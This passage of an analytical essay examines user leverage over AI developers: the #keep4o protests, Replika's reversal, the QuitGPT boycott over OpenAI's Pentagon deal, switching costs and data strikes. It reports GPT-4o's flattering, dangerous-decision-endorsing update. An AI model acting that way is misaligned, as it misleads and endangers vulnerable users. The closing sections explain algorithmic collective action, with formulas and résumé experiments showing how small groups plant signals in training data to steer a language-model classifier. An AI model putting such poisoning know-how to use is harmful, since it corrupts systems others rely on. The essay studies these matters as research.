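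The degree of surprise, the amount of usage, the available replacements and the legal risk all changed between August and February, so we cannot tell from two decisions which mattered most. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI reversed its decision in August because it had not thought it through and could easily undo it, whereas in February it had thought the decision through, had alternatives to offer, and expected to lose few customers.

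The promise that came with the August victory was also weak, because Altman never said how many days "plenty of notice" meant. Turley compared it to the notice OpenAI gives in the API, where the standard was six months, but ChatGPT users got 15 days. Protesters have the most bargaining power while the company is still embarrassed, so they should ask then for a published policy that states the number of days. A number makes a broken promise easy to prove, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will keep the promise. OpenAI has since given developers only half the notice stated in its own policy.

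### Replika's partial reversal

In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from its companion app, Replika. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. Many users were distraught, and Lai cites research in which they likened the change to their companion's death. In late March the company let people who had joined before 1 February switch back to the earlier version, but it did not offer newer users that choice.

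Replika's business depended on attached users much more than ChatGPT's does. In the game between users and a developer, L, the value of keeping the protesters, was large compared with what Luka gained from the restriction. Luka also found a way to give in without fully dropping the restriction. It gave long-standing users back what they had paid for but withheld it from all newcomers, whether children or adults.

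OpenAI could have made a similar offer in February 2026 by keeping GPT-4o for adults who already used it. That group would have shrunk as people left, though OpenAI would have had to keep an ageing model running for the rest. It did give its business and education customers an extra seven weeks of access.

### Whom the protesters represent

We can't tell from the posts or petitions what most ChatGPT users wanted. The 6,270 people whose posts Wu studied wrote almost ten each, so a feed full of #keep4o could make the crowd look larger than it was. The main petition's 23,930 signatures would be about 3% of the 800,000 people who may have been choosing GPT-4o each day. The other 97% may have agreed with the campaign, disliked it or never heard of it.

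A majority vote among all users would not settle the matter either, because it would give the same weight to someone who never opens the model menu and loses almost nothing if GPT-4o stays as to someone who talks to the model every night and loses a great deal if it goes. A small group with a lot at stake can have a better claim than a large group that is barely affected. But that argument works only while everyone else loses little, so it does not cover harm to other people who used the same model. The families who sued OpenAI have at least as much at stake as the protesters, and #keep4o does not represent them.

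The campaign's leaders may not have spoken for all its supporters. One of the three main demands in the press release was that OpenAI publish the weights of GPT-4o and another old model. In Wu's data, only 3.5% of posts that made a demand asked for long-term preservation or independent use of any kind, while 42% asked for continued access and 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility. *Save GPT-4o*, which asked for the weights, had 472 signatures by October, a tiny fraction of the number on the petition for access. Interest in the weights may have grown after Wu's data ended in March, because by then publishing them was one of the few ways left to get the model back.

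A better way to find out would have been to survey a random sample of people who had used GPT-4o in recent months, including those who had since stopped. OpenAI has the records to do this. It could have asked them what they used the model for, whether it had helped or harmed them, and what they would accept in its place.

### Attachment, flattery and dependence

The case against GPT-4o begins with the April 2025 update, which made the model praise whatever users told it and go along with plainly dangerous decisions. OpenAI undid the update within days, so protesters in August were not asking for it back. The episode shows how badly the model could go wrong, but not that it always behaved this way. OpenAI provided stronger evidence shortly before GPT-5 came out, when it acknowledged cases in which GPT-4o had failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence. The company also reported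 less unhealthy emotional reliance with GPT-5. The lawsuits' allegations are unproven, but a company has to take them seriously before a court rules.

The movement replies that critics mistake support for addiction. It describes GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" that helps neurodivergent people organise their thoughts and deal with others. In its survey of 604 users, 75% said the model had increased their real-world connections and 1% reported worse social outcomes. Among those who used it as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapists viewed it positively.

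These answers are good evidence that some people found the model useful, but they don't show how often it helped or harmed people. Campaigners ran the survey while trying to save the model. People the model had hurt were unlikely to take part, and someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may be the last to notice. The press release also compares the size of the benefit to that of antidepressants. A survey with no comparison group cannot support that comparison, because people whose lives were already improving might have given the same answers.

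Before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some users could mourn GPT-4o as they would a friend. Critics can cite that grief as proof of dependence, and the movement can cite it as proof that removing the model does harm, so it doesn't settle the argument. Both may be right, in which case OpenAI had a reason to end the relationship and a reason to do it slowly.

Users also have a claim to make their own choices, as adults do about friendships, alcohol and what they read. OpenAI sold GPT-4o partly on its human manner, so it has little standing to call users unwell for liking it. One OpenAI employee wrote in November 2025 that they hoped the model "dies soon". The movement reasonably demanded an apology for remarks like this, since mocking distressed customers protects nobody. But the claim to autonomy is weaker if the product affects a person's judgement, for example by agreeing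 with their delusions.

### Which demands deserved to win

The campaign made several demands, and the case for them varies a good deal.

The strongest case was for longer notice. Six months would have given people time to save conversations, try other models, and find other emotional support if they relied on GPT-4o for it. A company needs to be able to retire a model sooner in an emergency, but OpenAI did not present the February retirement as one.

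Users also deserved to know which model was answering them. Altman said in August that ChatGPT would start showing this, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Yet in September users had to work out for themselves that OpenAI was switching models. OpenAI could label the model and still send a person in crisis to a safer one. A few people might rephrase their messages to avoid the switch, but they can already do that once they notice the change in tone.

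Asking OpenAI not to delete the model was also reasonable, because storing a model costs little, puts no user at risk and leaves other options open. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists.

Continued access for existing adult users is harder to judge. A limited arrangement like Replika's would have respected people's choices without drawing in new users, and OpenAI could have combined it with warnings and checks for signs of crisis. Whether that would have been enough depends on how often the model harmed people in long conversations. OpenAI can estimate this better than anyone else, and it should have published what it knew before asking users to accept its judgement.

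The movement also wanted a "safety waiver" letting users opt out of the switching. It had a real grievance, because 79% of the accessibility users in its survey said the switching had made the model harder or impossible to use, and some avoided ChatGPT during a crisis for that reason. But a person who is losing touch with reality may be especially keen to opt out. The movement should instead have demanded that OpenAI publish how often it switches conversations by mistake and reduce those errors.

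Publishing the weights is the hardest demand to defend, because OpenAI could never take them back. Anyone could run the model without crisis checks or retrain it to be more flattering. The July coalition argued that OpenAI's own safety report from August 2024 had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings do not measure emotional dependence, the main worry about this model, and they predate the version the coalition wants by seven months.

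## Leaving together for another service

The #keep4o protesters had few alternatives because no rival could supply the model they wanted. People who object to a company's conduct are in a stronger position, since another chatbot will usually do most of what they need. In a boycott, they leave together, each giving up some convenience, and the developer loses subscriptions and goodwill, often to a direct competitor.

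### What gives a boycott force

Rutger Bregman, a historian who promoted the QuitGPT boycott of ChatGPT, argued in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy. His examples were the 1977 Nestlé and 2023 Bud Light boycotts, which both had a clear target and plenty of substitutes. Two successes picked by an advocate don't show how many narrow, easy boycotts failed. But the reasoning is sound, because only the most committed people will join if they have to give up something they need.

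A narrow demand also gives the company a way to end the boycott. The Nestlé boycotters wanted the company to change how it marketed baby formula, and they suspended the boycott in 1984 after it agreed to follow an international code. Bud Light's former customers hurt sales badly, but they objected to a promotion that had already run, so the brewer had little to offer that would bring them back.

Departures have to be visible too. A company learns little from a silent cancellation, as Hirschman noted, and other customers are more likely to join if they can see people leaving. Financial News (2026) reported that QuitGPT's supporters posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions. Organisers can also ask everyone to give the same reason when they cancel.

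Finally, the campaign should say what would bring people back, because a company gains little by giving in to customers who won't return. In the earlier game, the developer compared L, the value of keeping its users, with the 1 it gained from the new rule. Once users have left, giving in recovers only the part of L that comes from those who would return. If L is 1.5, giving in is worth 1.2 when 80% would return and 0.75 when half would. In the second case, the developer keeps the rule unless it fears that more users will leave. A campaign could make its offer more credible by collecting signed promises to resubscribe once the company meets a published condition.

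### From political donations to a Pentagon contract

QuitGPT began in early 2026, after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. In early February the organisers also objected on their website to advertisements in ChatGPT, its effects on vulnerable users, and a résumé-screening tool at the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They suggested open-source models, Claude or Gemini as replacements. They promised to end the campaign once OpenAI's executives committed to end all donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund.

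Cancelling was easy and the condition was clear, but the list of grievances was long. The campaign also wrote on its website of pushing OpenAI "over the edge" and making an example of ChatGPT. A company that reads this may doubt that any concession would end the campaign.

The boycott grew much larger at the end of February. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, on 27 February, Sam Altman, who had previously backed Anthropic's limits, announced that OpenAI had made its own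 deal with the Pentagon.

A Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, for the analytics company Sensor Tower, that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. Claude took first place in Apple's US App Store the same day. On 2 March OpenAI announced new language for its contract with the Department of War, and Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

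### What the new language changed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prints both versions of the surveillance terms. The first barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. The second adds that nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including through personal data that the government buys. Axios' *Scoop* explains that the first version would have let the Pentagon use location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

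These changes were improvements, but they left significant gaps. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to the word "intentionally", because the US government has long said that it collects Americans' communications only incidentally while watching foreigners. The clause also applies "consistent with applicable laws", which the government has often interpreted loosely. It does not protect people outside the United States who are not US nationals.

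The additions did not deal with weapons either, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out while welcoming the surveillance language (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The original contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control.

As further safeguards, OpenAI says it runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety software, involves staff with security clearances, and can end the contract if the government breaks it. But Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that the limits depend on authorities the government controls, and that the public hasn't seen the full contract. Outsiders can't check a classified military system by repeating test prompts, the way users can when a developer promises to fix a chatbot.

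### How the campaign counted its supporters

By mid-February the organisers claimed that more than 700,000 people had said on the website or social media that they were taking part. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* describes the same number as unverified pledges to cancel. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) says the total then rose to 1.5 million, including people who had shared boycott messages. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports a later claim of 2.5 million, covering people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or posted about the boycott.

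In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the non-profit Psst.org, the organisers estimated that the movement included 4.5 million people and had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, or about one for every 22 people. The introduction, however, credits the campaign with mobilising over four million people to cancel their subscriptions.

A big total helps recruit people, but it's a poor basis for negotiation because OpenAI knows how many subscriptions it has lost. The campaign could have published separate counts of pledges, posts and cancellations, and asked participants to submit dated cancellation receipts.

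### How many people left

The 295% rise means that if 1,000 people removed the app on Friday, about 3,950 removed it on Saturday. Lee does not give the number of uninstalls, so the rise alone doesn't show what share of users left. Over the four days to 3 March, average daily uninstalls were 200% higher than in the previous 30 days, or about triple. If, for example, one user in a thousand deletes the app on an ordinary day, four days at triple that rate would remove 12 in a thousand instead of 4, an extra 0.8% of users. Some people who deleted the app may have kept their accounts and subscriptions, since deleting it cancels neither.

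Lee's other figures also suggest a modest loss. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell 13% on Saturday, but people usually use chatbots less at weekends. Compared with the previous week, they fell only 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on Monday.

*Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), by Apptopia, another analytics company, measures each app's share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps. Epoch AI, a research institute, and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults which services they had used in the past week. These measures count different things, so their results may differ.

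| Source | Measure | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, for Sensor Tower | US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app | About four times the previous day's number on 28 February | No underlying count |
| Apptopia | Share of daily users among seven apps in the US | ChatGPT fell from 42% in February to 38.7% in March; Claude rose from about 4% to 10% | Covers only mobile apps |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | US adults who had used Claude in the past week | 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March, 4.3% in early April | No survey before the boycott grew |
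| OpenAI | Weekly users worldwide | More than 900 million in early March; 1.2 billion in September | Does not show who left or why |

In a growing market, an app's share can fall faster than its number of users. Apptopia's total for the seven apps grew 5% between February and March. If the apps had 100 daily users in February, ChatGPT had 42 of them. In March it had 38.7% of 105, or about 40.6, a fall of roughly 3%. Claude went from 4 to 10.5. ChatGPT's net loss of 1.4 was about a fifth of Claude's gain of 6.5. More people may have left ChatGPT than the net loss shows, since new users may have replaced some of them. Anyone who used both apps on the same day may also appear in both figures.

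The surveys give a better picture of the general public, but only about 50 to 90 people in each reported using Claude. The upward trend was barely statistically significant by the usual test, and would not be significant if Epoch AI corrected for having looked at ten services. The first survey ran on 3–5 March, several days after the uninstalls began, so it may already have included people who had switched. Epoch AI does not attribute the increase to any event.

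OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. ChatGPT might have grown even faster without the boycott, but it grew by about a third in seven months and did not collapse as the organisers had hoped.

### What the cancellations cost OpenAI

If 700,000 people really had cancelled $20 subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost $14 million a month, or $168 million a year. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, a projection based on current subscriptions and recent use. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports actual third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, which would be $40 billion over a full year at the same rate.

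The loss depends heavily on how many people had been paying. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, assumed one in twenty.

| Paying customers who cancelled | Lost revenue per year | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 (5% of 700,000) | $8.4 million | 0.02% |
| 200,000 (the organisers' estimate) | $48 million | 0.10% |
| 350,000 (half of 700,000) | $84 million | 0.17% |
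| 700,000 | $168 million | 0.34% |
| 4.5 million (everyone the campaign counted) | $1.08 billion | 2.2% |

OpenAI was smaller when the boycott began. Alberto puts its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in late 2025, so even 700,000 cancellations would have cost it at most about 0.8% of that revenue. The organisers also said their 200,000 cancellations had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so nobody could have observed such a fall. The organisers probably multiplied the lost revenue by a ratio of company value to sales.

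Leverage also depends on what the company would lose by making the demanded change, so total revenue is not the only sensible comparison. Quiroz-Gutierrez values the Pentagon deal at up to $200 million. A loss of $168 million a year would be close to the value of the whole contract, though 200,000 cancellations would cost much less. The deal was probably worth more to OpenAI than its price, because it also improved relations with the government. But OpenAI could add a surveillance clause without giving up the contract, so even a modest loss of customers might have made adding one worthwhile.

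The boycott had no clear effect on OpenAI's later finances. Revenue rose nearly 50% between the second and third quarters, after what The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* calls a period of slower growth. Lost subscribers may have contributed to the slower growth, but OpenAI was also losing ground to Anthropic among business customers. Annualised revenue stayed flat from late September to late November, which Landymore attributes largely to the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2.

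### Why OpenAI reopened the contract

The timing supports the organisers' claim that public pressure worked. OpenAI reached its deal on Friday, uninstalls jumped on Saturday, and the new language appeared on Monday. However, OpenAI came under several other kinds of pressure that weekend.

Nolan reports that many employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The OpenAI researcher Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly that the deal was not "worth it". A company can replace a $20 subscriber more easily than a leading researcher. Journalists and lawyers were also questioning the surveillance terms, and Altman tried to answer thousands of questions on X.

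The Pentagon had its own reasons to agree, since it had just broken with Anthropic and needed another supplier. Altman approached Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of research, and the two sides settled on new wording within days, though they had not formally signed it when Axios reported the change. A Pentagon official said the additions showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance'". If the Pentagon believed this, it gave up little by accepting them.

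OpenAI's concessions offer a partial test of these explanations. When the deal was announced, QuitGPT's published condition was an end to political donations. OpenAI instead tightened the surveillance clause, including the terms on purchased data, which Anthropic had also tried to negotiate. In their later interview, QuitGPT's organisers were still demanding an end to the donations, and had added a demand that OpenAI refuse to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

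Staff, lawyers and the earlier negotiations with Anthropic therefore probably influenced what changed more than the uninstalls did, though the uninstalls may have made OpenAI act faster. The test is imperfect because Brockman's donations were personal, and OpenAI may have had less control over them than over a contract. The organisers credit public and employee pressure together. OpenAI's records of cancellations and internal discussions from that weekend could help separate the effects of the two, but they are not public.

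Claude's growth also has more than one explanation. In its March report, Apptopia attributed Claude's success largely to a better product and advertising campaigns that encouraged people to install it. Claude had been rising since late January. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it ranked 42nd in the App Store before its Super Bowl adverts and had been in the top ten since. The share of users who stopped using Claude had also fallen from 55% in August to 36% in February, well before most of the new users arrived.

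A month later, Apptopia reported that Claude's daily users had risen 167% in March, which its head of research called "a step function, not a trend line". Gradual improvements can't easily explain such a sudden jump. The dispute probably led many people to try Claude, while the improvements gave them a reason to stay. But some may have come because Claude was in the news, not to punish OpenAI.

### How hard it is to leave a chatbot

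Bregman says people can cancel ChatGPT in ten seconds, but finding a full replacement takes longer. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* notes that many people have built ChatGPT into their work and private lives, so leaving involves more than choosing a different drink or pair of shoes. Switching costs are the time, data and habits a person loses by moving.

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, think these costs are negligible. In their survey from late 2025, 82% of the 170 people who gave complete answers had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months, and 53% had used at least three. But they recruited mainly through technology forums, and four in five respondents used chatbots daily. According to Alberto, only one in five chatbot users in general has more than one chatbot app installed.

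Regularly using several services is known as multi-homing. People who do this can leave one service easily because they already know another, but they can also make a boycott harder to notice. Someone protesting OpenAI's rules might send most questions to Claude but keep using ChatGPT for images, and perhaps still pay for both. OpenAI would see that the person was using ChatGPT less, but would not learn that they were protesting.

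Habit also keeps people from leaving. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had started with another chatbot rated it 2.82. Familiarity may explain part of this gap, though people who have already tried another service may also be harder to please. When asked about a 25% price rise, 35% of paying ChatGPT users said they would switch to a competitor or stop using AI tools. That figure comes from only 69 people, and fewer would probably leave than say they would.

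A chatbot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user, can make switching to another service much harder. In discussing a rise in Claude's subscription revenue, Lee mentions that Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing such notes into Claude. An import can carry over notes about a user's job, allergies and preferred writing style, but it can't reproduce the old model's personality.

The law helps a little by giving people a right to data portability. Under Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, they can get the personal data they have given a company in a machine-readable form and, where technically feasible, have it sent straight to another company. European regulators say in their guidance that the right does not cover what the company has inferred about a person, so it may not cover some of a chatbot's notes. The new service also has to be able to read the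 file. A campaign should therefore tell people to export and check their data before they delete an account. Some users shared guides to moving from ChatGPT to Claude during the boycott, and AI agents may eventually handle the move for them.

People who switch to an open-weight model do not depend on its developer's service, but they need suitable hardware or a company to host the model, and it may be less capable than the chatbot they left. Moving to another commercial chatbot is easier, but it subjects them to a different developer's decisions, and their conversations may help improve that developer's models.

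The substitute also has to differ on the issue that made people leave. Anthropic rejected two military uses of Claude, but it had worked with the Pentagon and was still willing to do so within those limits. Someone who opposed all military work would have had the same objection to Claude. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) calls for a boycott of the whole technology because of its risks. People who join such a boycott can't switch to a rival chatbot, so they have to give up much more.

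### Whether users lose power as a service grows

As a service grows, its users can lose leverage even if they remain just as willing to leave. When Alberto wrote, OpenAI had roughly 50 million paying subscribers, so 700,000 cancellations would have been 1.4% of the total. For a company with 5 million subscribers, the same number would have been 14%. Olson's collective action problem also gets worse as the group grows.

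Steinsson, in *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms*, argues that users lose influence over online platforms as the platforms age. A new platform needs users and faces credible competitors, so it listens to complaints. Once it dominates its market, users find it harder to coordinate leaving, and their threat to leave loses its force. Businesses and governments then gain influence because they can threaten the platform with advertising boycotts, lawsuits or regulation. Users can keep some power if they win formal rights early, as Wikipedia's editors did.

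Steinsson compares Facebook, Wikipedia, Digg and Reddit. Digg, a site for sharing news links, ignored its users at a critical moment, and many moved to Reddit, a smaller but credible alternative. Leaving Facebook was harder. In an internal survey from 2011, people who had tried its new rival, Google+, reported difficulty persuading their friends to join. A social network is of little use without the people its users want to reach, so friends have to move together.

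That part of the argument applies less to chatbots. A person can move to Claude without asking anyone else, and it will answer just as well if their friends stay with ChatGPT. This helps explain how ChatGPT's share of daily users in the US could fall from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, mostly before the Pentagon dispute. Leaving could become harder as chatbots store more personal history, connect to other software and add shared workspaces. If users want guaranteed export tools or long notice before changes, they should demand them while moving is still easy.

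Steinsson's point about businesses already applies to OpenAI. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that business customers provided more than half of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. QuitGPT's organisers describe a campaigner at the University of Edinburgh who gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel its OpenAI contract, worth over $1 million a year. Cancelling it would cost OpenAI about as much revenue as losing 4,200 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. The organisers did not say that the university had agreed.

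### People who cannot leave

An institution's contract also keeps people using a service they would like to leave. An employee can cancel a personal ChatGPT subscription and still have to use their employer's version at work. They could lose their job for refusing, and OpenAI would still receive its fee. Students are in a similar position if a university builds one company's chatbot into its courses. To change services, employees and students have to persuade whoever signed the contract, preferably before it comes up for renewal. A petition will be more convincing if it names a replacement that meets the institution's needs.

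People who are affected by an AI system but don't use it have even less power. The surveillance clause in the Pentagon contract matters most to people the government might watch, many of whom may never have used ChatGPT. A job applicant whose résumé is screened for ICE by an OpenAI model cannot cancel ICE's account. These people depend on customers to leave on their behalf, and those customers may return once the company fixes the part that bothered them. The March amendment gave American subscribers worried about domestic surveillance some reason to return to ChatGPT, but it gave no new protection to foreigners the Pentagon might monitor.

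## Withholding or altering data

People who can't leave a service can still withhold, redirect or alter the conversations, ratings and uploads that the developer uses to improve its systems.

| Method | What people do | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Stop supplying data together, or delete what they have supplied | Some of the quality of its later systems |
| Conscious data contribution | Give their data to a competitor | Part of its lead over that competitor |
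| Algorithmic collective action | Change their data or behaviour in a coordinated way | Some control over what its system learns |

People who produce a lot of valuable data, such as journalists, can also bargain as a group by threatening to withhold the data and offering to supply it on agreed terms.

Joining a data strike can take very little effort. Some chatbots have a setting that lets the company train on a user's conversations, and a striker only has to switch it off. But the missing data affects the company only when it next trains a model, which may be months later.

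### Why a strike needs so many people

Strikes are most effective where old data quickly lose their value, because a trained model keeps what it has already learned. A music service needs recent data on people's tastes, but a chatbot that has learned grammar will retain it even if a million people stop using the chatbot. Developers can also fill gaps with other people's data or with model-generated text.

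The other difficulty is that each additional person's data usually adds less than the last person's. A company with data from ten million people can lose the data of one million and hardly notice.

The same pattern helps people who give their data to a competitor, because a small company has much more to gain from the data. In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht simulated this tactic and found that, in some cases, when 20% of a large company's users gave their data to a small competitor, the competitor got 80% of the way to the large company's best performance.

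A simple curve shows how different the two tactics can be. Suppose a system's performance is s^0.14, where s is the share of users whose data the company has and 1 is the best performance possible with everyone's data. A company with data from 20% of users then performs at 0.2^0.14, or about 0.80, which roughly matches Vincent and Hecht's result. If the same 20% of users go on strike instead, the large company still has 80% of the data and performs at 0.8^0.14, or about 0.97. Four in five users would have to strike to reduce its performance to 0.80. Real systems won't follow this curve exactly, and Vincent and Hecht's 80% performance figure comes from the more favourable simulations.

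### What can go wrong with giving data to a competitor

People first have to export their data. Data portability laws help, but *Data Leverage* notes that it is not yet clear how useful the exported files are to other companies. A chatbot's terms may also forbid people from using its answers to train a competing model, and a conversation may contain private details about somebody else.

Contributors can choose data that improve a particular ability. For example, speakers of a language that the leading chatbot handles badly could give their corrected translations to a competitor. *Data Leverage* also suggests leaving out old data, because recommendations sometimes improve when people remove records of what they used to like.

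Users' data will probably help a chatbot developer catch up with a rival less than it helped the companies in the simulations, because a developer also needs computing power and skilled staff. Giving data to a competitor is also hard to use as a bargaining chip. Strikers can offer to resume supplying data if the company gives in, but people who have already handed their data to a competitor can't easily take it back. People who want a concession would therefore do better to threaten the move before making it, though those who only want a better alternative to exist can start at once.

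### How a shared signal changes what a system learns

A group can change its data instead of withholding it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) calculates how large such a group has to be. In the paper's model, a company trains a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, on data from many people. For example, a freelancing site might use one to tag each résumé with the skills it seems to show.

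The members of the group all add the same small signal to their data and pair it with the outcome they want, and the classifier learns to connect the two. The model uses these quantities:

- α is the group's share of the people whose data the company trains on.
- ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal.
- Δ measures how strongly ordinary data with the signal point to a different outcome. It is the largest gap, across all such data, between the probability of the likeliest outcome and the probability of the outcome the group wants. It is 0 if the wanted outcome is already the likeliest and 1 if the data always point to another one.
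- S(α) is the group's success rate, the chance that the trained classifier gives the wanted outcome to a randomly chosen person's data after somebody adds the signal.

If the classifier makes the best possible predictions from its training data, then

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ.

Suppose the company has 100,000 records, Δ is 1 and ξ is 0.001, so one ordinary record in a thousand already carries the signal. A group with 1% of the records adds 1,000 examples that pair the signal with the wanted outcome, while the other 99,000 records contain 99 examples that pair it with other outcomes. The formula then guarantees a success rate of 1 − 99/1,000, or about 0.90. A group with 0.1% of the records adds only 100 examples, and the remaining records contain about as many that pair the signal with other outcomes, so the guarantee falls almost to zero.

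This is a minimum, so the smaller group might still succeed. It could also choose a rarer signal. If only one ordinary record in ten thousand carried it, the same 0.1% would have a guarantee of about 0.90.

Real classifiers make imperfect predictions. Hardt and colleagues describe the imperfection with ε, the amount by which the probabilities behind a classifier's choices may differ from those in its training data. The full formula, for ε below 0.5, is

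S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] · ξ.

With the 1% group, an ε of 0.1 lowers the guarantee from 0.90 to 0.88, and an ε of 0.4 lowers it to about 0.50. Training a more accurate classifier therefore doesn't protect a company, because a classifier that follows its data more closely also follows the group's signal more closely.

An organiser would have trouble using the formula to plan a campaign because, as *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out, a real group doesn't have access to the quantities in it. Members can estimate some of them by pooling their own data, but the company can see the data of all its users.

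### Making a system ignore something

A planted signal helps only people who use it. A group that objects to the rule itself may want the classifier to ignore a characteristic, such as age, for everybody. In Hardt and colleagues' version of this, members pair their data with whatever outcome would be likeliest if nobody knew their age. If the classifier makes the best possible predictions, the guarantee is

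S(α) ≥ 1 − 2 · ((1 − α)/α) · τ,

where S(α) is now the share of people for whom age makes no difference to the result. The new term, τ, is the average over people of the largest change in any outcome's probability when age is known.

If τ is 0.05, a group with 1% of the data has no guarantee. With 10% it has a guarantee of 0.10, and it needs half the data to reach 0.90. Removing a pattern found in everyone's data therefore takes far more people than adding a new one. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) describes later work in which only members of a minority relabel their data, to make a classifier treat their group more fairly.

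### The résumé experiments

Hardt and colleagues tested planted signals on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing site. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag résumés with up to ten skills, using 25,000 of the résumés for training and the rest for testing.

A group that changed both the text and the skill tags of its résumés consistently controlled the result with fewer than 125 altered résumés, or less than 0.5% of the training data. The rarity of the signal mattered, but how often it appeared within a résumé made little difference.

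People on a real site may not be able to choose their own tags, so the researchers also tried changing only the text, and only in résumés that already had the wanted tag. Once about 10% of those résumés carried the signal, the model included the wanted tag among its predictions, but it did not reliably rank that tag first. The altered résumés made up 1% of the training data when the tag was database administrator and 5% when it was software developer, a much more common tag.

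When the researchers replaced some of the other tags with random ones, the text-only method became much better at controlling the top prediction. The group has to compete with whatever else the model can learn from the data, and random tags weaken that competition. Longer training also helped the group, as the formula suggests.

These experiments show that a small group can influence a classifier if everything goes to plan. The researchers altered the résumés themselves, so nobody had to recruit 125 freelancers or check that they had followed the instructions. They also knew that the model would train on every altered résumé.

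### Who would bother to join

Hardt and colleagues add Olson's problem to their model. Joining costs each person c. A member gets a benefit equal to the success rate S(α), while someone who stays out gets only a fraction γ of it. It is worth joining if

S(α) > c/(1 − γ).

Suppose c is 0.2. If outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once the group's success rate passes 0.4, and from then on the group can sustain itself. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the success rate would have to pass 2, which is impossible.

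A group that plants a signal in its data could keep outsiders from benefiting by keeping the signal secret, but it would then be harder to recruit strangers. A group that makes a classifier ignore age can't exclude outsiders, because every older applicant benefits whether or not they joined. People therefore have the least reason to join this kind of effort, even though it needs the most participants and comes closest to changing a rule.

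### Confused members and rival groups

Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, repeated the résumé experiment with members who misunderstood their instructions. Some used the wrong signal, and others put the right signal in the wrong place. In the worst cases, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to just under 60%.

A group with 0.25% of the data, in which 10% of members made mistakes, did better than a group twice as large in which 40% did. The larger group still had more correct examples (0.30% of the data, compared with 0.225%), so the faulty ones must have interfered with them. For an organiser, teaching the existing members properly may help more than doubling their number.

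Groups can also interfere with each other by accident. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) tested two groups that each wanted a different tag and used a different signal. Each could succeed nearly 100% of the time alone, but success could fall to nearly 25% when both acted at once. The software that broke the text into pieces for the model treated the two signals as identical, so the model received contradictory examples. In one comparison, one group had to be almost twice as large as the other to succeed.

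In a second experiment, which used film ratings, groups trying to promote some films interfered with groups trying to push down others, even though their members had very different tastes. The size of a group mattered more than how alike its members were.

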